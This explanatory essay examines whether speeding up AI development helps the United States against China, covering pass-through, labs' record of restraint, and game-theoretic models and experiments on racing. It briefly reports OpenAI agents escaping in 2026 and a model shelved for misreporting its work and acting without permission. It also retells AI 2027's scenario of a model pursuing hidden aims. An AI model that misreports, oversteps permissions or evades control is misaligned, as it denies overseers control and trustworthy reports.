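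All of these authors had something to gain. Aschenbrenner's investment fund profits if the United States builds more power stations and data centers. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and says Chinese labs copy its models, and American labs might buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan, was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House and had invested in many technology companies. Each put the most weight on the half of the policy that suited them. These interests are a reason to check the premises separately, but they don't make any premise false.

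The politics has gone less smoothly than the essays predicted. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner expected governments to tighten security as AI improved, but Washington made commercial deals and loosened some export controls. Rendall and colleagues take the decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The argument calls for the United States to speed up while firmly denying China access to the technology, so by its own logic, speeding up without that denial is a worse policy.

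### Whether the rival will keep going

One objection to American AI laws is that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this objection was "absolutely correct". No authority stands above the two governments, and he expected them to race by default. He had heard that China showed little interest when American officials raised AI safety.

The evidence since then mostly supports him. China has reasons to keep developing AI whether or not it is racing the United States, and neither government has agreed to limit training.

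Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that winning is what counts. If China will continue whatever happens, the United States has a good reason not to stop. But it doesn't follow that the United States should go faster than it otherwise would, because speeding up could make an accident more likely without leaving China behind.

The premise that China "will not stop" also covers only how China would respond to an American halt. The argument depends on how China would respond to the United States speeding up. China might spend more, steal more and take fewer precautions. The premise would then be true, but the American lead would grow less than planned. A less capable follower may also slow down without deciding to when the leader slows, because it has fewer new methods and outputs to copy.

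Amodei did say that China could change course if there were a truly convincing demonstration that AI was about to endanger civilization. He told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task". The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 led Amodei himself to call for slower progress and may have helped bring about the US-China dialogue, but it has not persuaded either government to hold back its labs.

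### What speed does to the gap

How speeding up affects a country's lead depends on pass-through, the share of a change in the leader's speed that carries over to its rival. When American labs speed up, Chinese labs can speed up too by learning from published research, training on American models' outputs, stealing secrets, or getting more money from a government that has seen what American labs can do.

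The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that at present speeds the leader is 24 months from a dangerous level of AI and the rival is 30 months away, a gap of 6 months. If the leader goes 50% faster, it needs 24 / 1.5 = 16 months. If none of that speedup passes through to the rival, the rival still needs 30 months. If half passes through, the rival goes 25% faster and needs 30 / 1.25 = 24 months. If all of it passes through, the rival also goes 50% faster and needs 30 / 1.5 = 20 months.

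| Policy | Leader arrives (month) | Rival arrives (month) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Leader 50% faster, no pass-through | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| Leader 50% faster, half pass-through | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| Leader 50% faster, full pass-through | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Rival 20% slower | 24 | 37.5 | 13.5 |
| Leader 20% slower, half pass-through | 30 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Both 20% slower | 30 | 37.5 | 7.5 |

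If k is the pass-through, the gap after the leader speeds up is

30 / (1 + 0.5k) − 16

and this equals the original 6 months when k is about 0.73. In this example, then, haste widens the lead if less than roughly three-quarters of the extra speed reaches the rival, and shrinks it otherwise. The premise that speeding up widens the lead is a claim about the size of k.

Slowing the rival by 20% widens the gap almost as much as speeding up the leader does in the best case, and the leader doesn't reach the dangerous level any sooner. If only the leader slows, the gap shrinks, but both sides reach that level later. If both slow equally, the gap in months grows a little because the rival needs longer to do the same remaining work.

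Speeding up shortens preparation time even where it widens the gap. Safety researchers, lawmakers and the owners of vulnerable computer systems have 16 months to get ready instead of 24. The leader can restore the lost time by stopping just short of the dangerous level and waiting 8 months, so that it crosses no earlier than month 24. With no pass-through, that wait uses up 57% of its 14-month lead. With half pass-through, it uses up the whole lead, and with full pass-through the rival crosses first, in month 20.

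Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on safety. In the example, a leader that follows this rule crosses in month 25.5 if it never speeds up, in month 19.5 if it speeds up with no pass-through, and in month 18 if it speeds up with half pass-through. If it slows the rival instead, it crosses a little after month 27.

Supporters of haste can reply that some months are more useful than others. Researchers probably learn more about a dangerous model by studying one that is nearly dangerous than by studying weaker, earlier ones, which is the point of Amodei's comparison with bacteria. Suppose a month of waiting at the edge is worth w ordinary months of preparation. With no pass-through and a quarter of the lead spent on waiting, haste gives the equivalent of 16 + 3.5w ordinary months and the original speed gives 24 + 1.5w, so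 haste is better for safety only if w is more than 4. With half pass-through, w has to be more than 16. A factor of 4 is conceivable, but 16 is much less plausible. If the leader were willing to spend its entire lead on waiting, w could be much lower, and with no pass-through any value above 1 would be enough.

The example is much simpler than reality. Labs don't move at constant speed, and nobody would know exactly where the dangerous level was, so a leader in a hurry might pass it before deciding to wait.

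### How much haste would pass through

No one has measured pass-through directly, but the events of 2026 suggest that it is substantial. The measured lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, shrank between the spring and December, even though American labs were speeding up. Unless the change of method explains this, Chinese labs must have sped up a good deal too. This is only loose evidence, because better AI coding tools would have helped both sides even without any copying, but it does count against a pass-through near zero.

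Parrack, of the research group Forethought, points out that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against spies working for a state. A rival that stole a model would gain all of the leader's progress at once. Aschenbrenner wanted to secure the labs before speeding up for this reason. But security takes time to build, so a country that speeds up before its labs are secure may speed up its rival too. Even without theft, a leader speeds up its rivals to some extent. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he is writing mainly about companies that copy one another.

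It is also unclear how much a government can speed up its labs. The Action Plan's first priority is removing rules, but in 2025 no federal law required developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so there was little to remove. Faster permits for power lines and data centers probably help more, since American labs are short of electricity, but the permits take a year or more to have much effect, and some of the new capacity goes to serving customers.

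Pushing for speed can also slow a lab down. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. He suggests a steadier pace might have been just as fast. That is hard to test, because a careful lab also has failed runs, but it makes a 50% increase look optimistic.

### Whether leaders spend their leads on caution

The safety margin is the part of a lead that the leader can use for caution before the rival catches up. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right, for example by doing extra work on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) while AI was rapidly improving itself. According to Bauschard, Amodei argued in September 2026 that the size of democracies' lead over Chinese projects limited how much they could slow down.

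That limit is tight, because a quarter of a three-to-eight-month lead is only about three weeks to two months. But Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 would provide that much time only if the United States used up nearly all of it. The sixth premise therefore holds only if the United States has a far bigger lead than it does now, or if progress in China slows too.

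A larger American lead over China also does not make it easier for an individual lab to delay a model for safety, because the lab still competes with other American labs. Suppose the best American lab is a year ahead of China and a month ahead of the next American lab. If it delays a model by three months, it will still be nine months ahead of China, but it will have fallen behind its American rival and lost customers, investors and some of its researchers.

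Amodei's answer is the law. He told ChinaTalk that Western companies can all come under the same rules, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. He added in September 2026 that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. This is a good answer, but it means a lead becomes a safety margin only if the leading country regulates its labs. Supporters of speeding up tend to treat such regulation as an obstacle. A government that followed the Action Plan's advice to cut red tape could end up with a wide lead and no way to make its labs use it for safety.

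Labs that were ahead have a short and mixed record of restraint. In the best example, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began selling Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller.

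Google had a similar experience. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public, partly out of concern about what it might say. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google released its own chatbot, Bard. In both cases the pressure came from a company in San Francisco, when Chinese labs were no threat to either firm. OpenAI did take about seven months between training GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023, and spent part of that time on safety work, when nobody else had a comparable model on the market.

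Written promises have followed the same pattern. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out safeguards for each level of ability and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

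Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This writes the sixth premise into company policy. But the lead must be over all other developers, so a two-year American lead over China would not count if OpenAI were two months behind. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at GovAI, had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an earlier version of the policy had a footnote allowing it to lower its standards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause.

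More recent cases are somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave its partners time to repair their software before attackers got a similar model. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, days or weeks before launch, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that OpenAI cancelled it because it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and because it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

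OpenAI gave up a release under heavy competition, with no comfortable lead over Anthropic or anyone else. So labs can be cautious without a wide lead, at least when a model misbehaves badly enough to be a poor product. But OpenAI kept developing. It said it would turn to making its future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable. If the main fear is loss of control, what a lab does with an unreleased model matters at least as much as whether it releases the model, because the model can already write code and run experiments inside the company.

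In November 2026, when its models were at or near the top of the public rankings, Anthropic began holding itself to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This is the closest a leading lab has come to slowing its own research. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. It is too early to know how much the new limit slows Anthropic's progress, or whether Anthropic would keep it if a competitor pulled ahead.

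### The slowdown branch of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors worked through a decision of this kind in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025. An American company called OpenBrain has the best AI, and a Chinese competitor is about two months behind after Chinese spies steal an earlier model. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, which by then does most of the company's research, is working toward aims of its own. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

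The story then has two endings. In one, the committee makes quick fixes and carries on because it fears China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, a narrow majority votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the model, brings in outside safety researchers, and rebuilds from an older system whose reasoning people can read, and the new models stay under human control.

AI 2027 doesn't treat a two-month lead as enough for this by itself. In the slowdown ending, the president also forces the other American labs to hand their computing power to OpenBrain, so that it can be careful and still stay ahead. The merger removes the domestic competitors that would otherwise have overtaken OpenBrain. It also leaves a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, and AI 2027 says the ending is not a recommendation. A story can't show that leaders would choose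 caution, but this one shows how much has to go right for a small lead to make caution possible. The researchers have to find the evidence in time, the committee has to believe it, and the government has to be ready to take over an industry.

### Attacks on the argument as a whole

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. But if governments believe this, a state that is losing has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the winner before it finishes. The contestants will also take greater risks of losing control of the AI, because they fear coming second. And if one side wins and keeps control, it will hold more power than democratic institutions were built to restrain. If superintelligence would not give its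 owner such an advantage, there is much less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint to a race as long as it could be confident that the other was restraining itself too. That differs from a situation in which each would do better by racing whatever the other did. (Game theorists have modeled both.)

Rendall and colleagues' argument is stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Anthropic. Someone can believe that leading brings important but limited power, such as the ability to get into a rival's networks or win a war at sea. That power might be worth competing for, but not worth starting a nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining it. Rendall and colleagues themselves see reasons to doubt that the loser would attack, because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence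 as science fiction until late in the race. But a supporter who replies that the prize is limited must also accept that it justifies only a limited risk of losing control of AI.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, an online essay from October 2024. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Tegmark argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that rushed to build it first would lose control of it. He called this a suicide race that neither democracies nor autocracies could win. He wanted countries to build AI tools for specific purposes, such as medicine, and to forbid AGI until its makers could show that they could control it. He expected China to do this for its own sake, because the Communist Party doesn't want to lose power to a machine.

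Amodei replies, in effect, that the chance of disaster is not fixed. In his November essay he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that the people who build it can make the risks very small through the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn to control AI in the time available, which haste shortens on either view.

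Amodei has moved toward his critic Tegmark on this point, though he didn't adopt Tegmark's ban. When he called for pacing in September 2026, he kept the entente strategy's policy of denial but largely gave up its push for speed. The shift is significant because he is one of the best-known supporters of one-sided acceleration, and he now wants his own side to go more slowly.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues list three dangers: the United States could lose the race it started, the race could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They object that Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead depends on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and on Washington then being able to either pressure Beijing into a safety regime or disarm China at an acceptable cost. The plan also depends on the American government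 wanting a safety regime, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims.

That last charge looks a little too strong after September 2026, when the administration signed its safety accord with six companies and opened the dialogue with China. But the accord is voluntary, and nothing in it commits the government to use a lead to proceed more cautiously. As for the danger of losing, a supporter of haste could reply that the United States is more likely to fall behind if it doesn't try. This is a fair point about a race that is already under way, but it is weaker if, as Ó hÉigeartaigh warns, American haste turns China from a fast follower into a determined competitor. The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar charge against *Situational Awareness*.

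Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States should research safety and share the results, even with China. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for the United States too. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI more reliable. It is good for safety techniques to spread to a rival, but some techniques that make a model obey its owner also make it more useful to an army or a police force, so a lab has to decide which ones it can safely share.

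## What game theory and experiments say about racing

When Katzke and Futerman call the competition a trust dilemma, they are using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game theorist lists each player's choices and assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for how good each outcome is for them. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, so the models are mainly useful for working out what a person with certain beliefs about AI should conclude, and which of those beliefs matter most.

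### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if both keep quiet than if both inform. The table below applies this to the two countries with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is America's payoff, the second is China's, and higher is better.

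| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (a payoff of 5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 4 if both paused.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after hares gets nothing.

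| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 5 to 3. Each country now does best by pausing if the other pauses and by racing if the other races. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. With these numbers, the United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to pause. But a stag hunt can still end in a race if being left behind is bad enough. If pausing alone were worth −5 instead of 1, the United States would need to be almost 90% sure that China would pause.

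Which game applies depends on whether a state would rather race alone than stop together with its rival. A state that races alone will probably win, but it may lose control of its AI. If winning safely is worth 1, stopping together 0.8, and losing control 0, racing alone is better only when the chance of losing control is below 20%. An official who puts that chance at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at 30% is in a stag hunt, even if they agree about everything else.

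The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out that payoff table and rejects it. They argue that racing is more dangerous and less beneficial than its supporters think, and that it makes the rival more likely to race. A simple payoff table can't include that last effect, because it treats the rival's choice as independent of one's own. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders.

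The two countries may also be playing more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, the two countries could still have a decent chance of agreeing on how to test models even if they fail to agree on speed.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The tables allow only racing or pausing, but a developer can also race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and later modelers treat the paper as a starting point.

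Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

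Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by d. If the leader picks safety s, the follower can finish first only by going below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − d, so that is its payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. The follower will therefore cut its precautions and overtake whenever

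s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader would always rather win back first place than lose, so it cuts its own precautions in reply, and both teams ratchet downward a little at a time. They stop when the leader reaches

s = d/e

because the follower would now have to take more risk than it thinks winning is worth. If d is as large as e or larger, the follower never wants to overtake, and the leader can choose complete safety. This matches the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give for teams that know each other's capabilities.

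| Enmity (e) | Leader's advantage (d) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

An advantage of 0.25 means the leader could take a quarter of all possible precautions and still keep up with an equally determined rival that took none. It does not measure the lead in months.

In this model, a wider lead and less enmity both help, and halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. People who want a large American lead and people who want better relations with Beijing can both cite it.

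In the model, the leader can use its advantage only for safety, whereas a real lab can use it for other things. When there are more than two teams, d is the gap between the best team and the next best, which may be another American lab. The model also takes capabilities as given, so it doesn't show whether speeding up would increase d or, with high pass-through, reduce it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both choose complete safety. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. Cutting corners would bring a team that knows nothing only an uncertain gain in its chances of winning, but a team that knows its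 rival is almost level has a strong reason to do it.

But when enmity is low and precautions affect speed much more than capability does, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually makes things worse. In the same example, when no team knows any team's strength, including its own, increasing the number of teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

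### When pausing is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) covers disasters whose harm is many times greater than the value of the prize, which Armstrong and colleagues did not consider. It models two states that each choose once, either to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If a state that raced wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

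A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the prize. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. The odds of winning depend on the capability gap, which states race, and σ, a measure of how uncertain the technology is.

For evenly matched states, the appendix formulas give two values of C at which a state's best choice changes. Below the lower value, each state races whatever the other does. Between the two values, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, as in the stag hunt. Above the higher value, each pauses even if the other is racing, so the states don't need an agreement.

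| Assumptions | Lower value of C | Higher value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk from racing instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Each of the last three rows changes one assumption from the first. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, and so does uncertainty, because a state is then less sure that cutting corners will win it the race. An official who thinks loss of control could kill everyone would probably put C far above 9 and should want to pause in every row. An official who sees it as an expensive accident that people could clean up would put C below 1 and should race in nearly every row.

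The last row also shows a weakness in the model. As expected, a lower risk makes racing more attractive to a state whose rival pauses. But it also lowers the higher value, which makes a state more willing to pause when its rival races. This happens because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing, so reducing the danger also reduces the speed gained. Real developers might gain a lot of speed at little risk, or little speed at high risk.

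A comfortable American lead could make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other assumptions of the first row unchanged. The leader will then pause against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, partly because it would still win 62% of the time. The follower will race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

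Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Most of their evidence comes from open letters, American polls, and American and British government initiatives. Trump has since revoked one of those initiatives, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The evidence reveals little about how Chinese leaders rate the danger, but in the model, a moratorium depends on both governments being worried. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so their published formulas and assumptions are worth checking.

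*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, has been credited with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. The model also accounts for what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI.

### Two developers and a rising safety threshold

Real developers can change speed and respond to each other, but models in which each developer chooses only once leave this out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from Amodei's call for pacing and ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

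At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to raise its AI's capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

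The result depends on how dangerous it would be to race forever, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single average rate of disaster:

- If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing together. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down while the other races. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

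One of their examples uses those values and a rate of 0.9, in the middle range. A firm that is slightly ahead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, the firm earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit by slowing and then racing again, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing all along. But if the rival will also pace once it has caught up, slowing down is the better choice. The firm's decision depends on what it expects the rival to do later, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

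Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so a leader has a selfish reason to share safety methods with its rival, as Rendall and colleagues recommend. Starting late makes pacing harder. If AI is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means too much lost profit and too many dangerous months, so the leader in the model races forever.

Labs usually have stronger models than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also add a delay before each firm can see the other's progress. A firm that secretly races throughout a delay of length L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. The firms can't sustain pacing when the danger is low. When the danger is moderate, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is very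 high, they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the labs, one of Amodei's proposals, could shorten the delay.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this result. Its teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for most of the AI competition, because developers release several models a year.

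Treating the race as a repeated game may be less realistic near the end. If one side is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the other won't get another turn to retaliate. The results of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which assumes that the first to AGI takes nearly everything, fit this. In its model, verifying each other's research slows the race while AGI is in development but makes the final stage less stable. Rivals always deploy AGI earlier than a planner who cared about everyone's losses would, and the harm from deploying too early grows with how damaging a global disaster would be.

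### How much of the hurry comes from racing

Even a lab with no competitors would want its profits sooner rather than later. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the labs' speed comes from competition. His model covers three American labs, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

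At racing speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. If a rule held all three labs to the same research effort, at the level that maximized their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

A racing lab goes faster than the common rule would allow because it hopes to beat the other labs to a commercial prize, and because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Gan removes these motives one at a time. If he removes the contest for the prize first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap.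 The contest's share of the gap averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan partly built a strong contest into his model. He assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. His common rule is also hard to take literally, since the labs would spend 0.06% of their compute on research for almost six years. The rule would look much less attractive if the payoffs included the labs' income from customers or the public's benefits from better AI, both of which Gan leaves out.

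A delay of at most 12 months, the low end of the lead that Anthropic hopes for, is easier to imagine. The best common rule within that limit reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. If only one lab adopts the slow pace of the unlimited rule, the other two cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the unlimited rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

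Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if each had to publish its research findings immediately, because no lab can get ahead by hurrying when its rivals receive everything it learns. But those findings would also reach Chinese labs. Because the model leaves out Chinese labs, it supports a rule that covers every American lab but can't show how much of the benefit would disappear if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

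### People as players

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such races. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. About 44% of those they analyzed were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a new technology.

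In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The table shows what a player earned in a round, in the experiment's own currency.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

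Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players in the 60% and 90% groups should therefore have been much more careful than those in the 10% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people in the 90% group would play more safely than those in the 60% group, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. People's general willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

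The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. This fits the stag hunt, in which players do what they expect the other to do. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one player's move caused the other's.

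The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded the player's first move. In a simpler model that ignored how position and previous moves combine, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, possibly by chance. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that falling behind makes people reckless, but it falls far short of showing this.

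Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. Mutual Unsafe play also paid more per round than mutual Safe play, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Loss of control over AI would hurt both countries. If a setback in the game hurt both players, people might play more carefully, or they might leave the caution to the other player.

### Language models as players

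In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same two-player game and compared how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied much more than most of the models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, the human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was in front, which resembles the behavior of a player afraid of falling behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose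 Unsafe more often when it was in front than when it was last.

Some models may not be following the game. In the researchers' test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Showing it the arithmetic for each choice raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. The researchers didn't run this test on the models in the table, so nobody knows how well those models followed the game.

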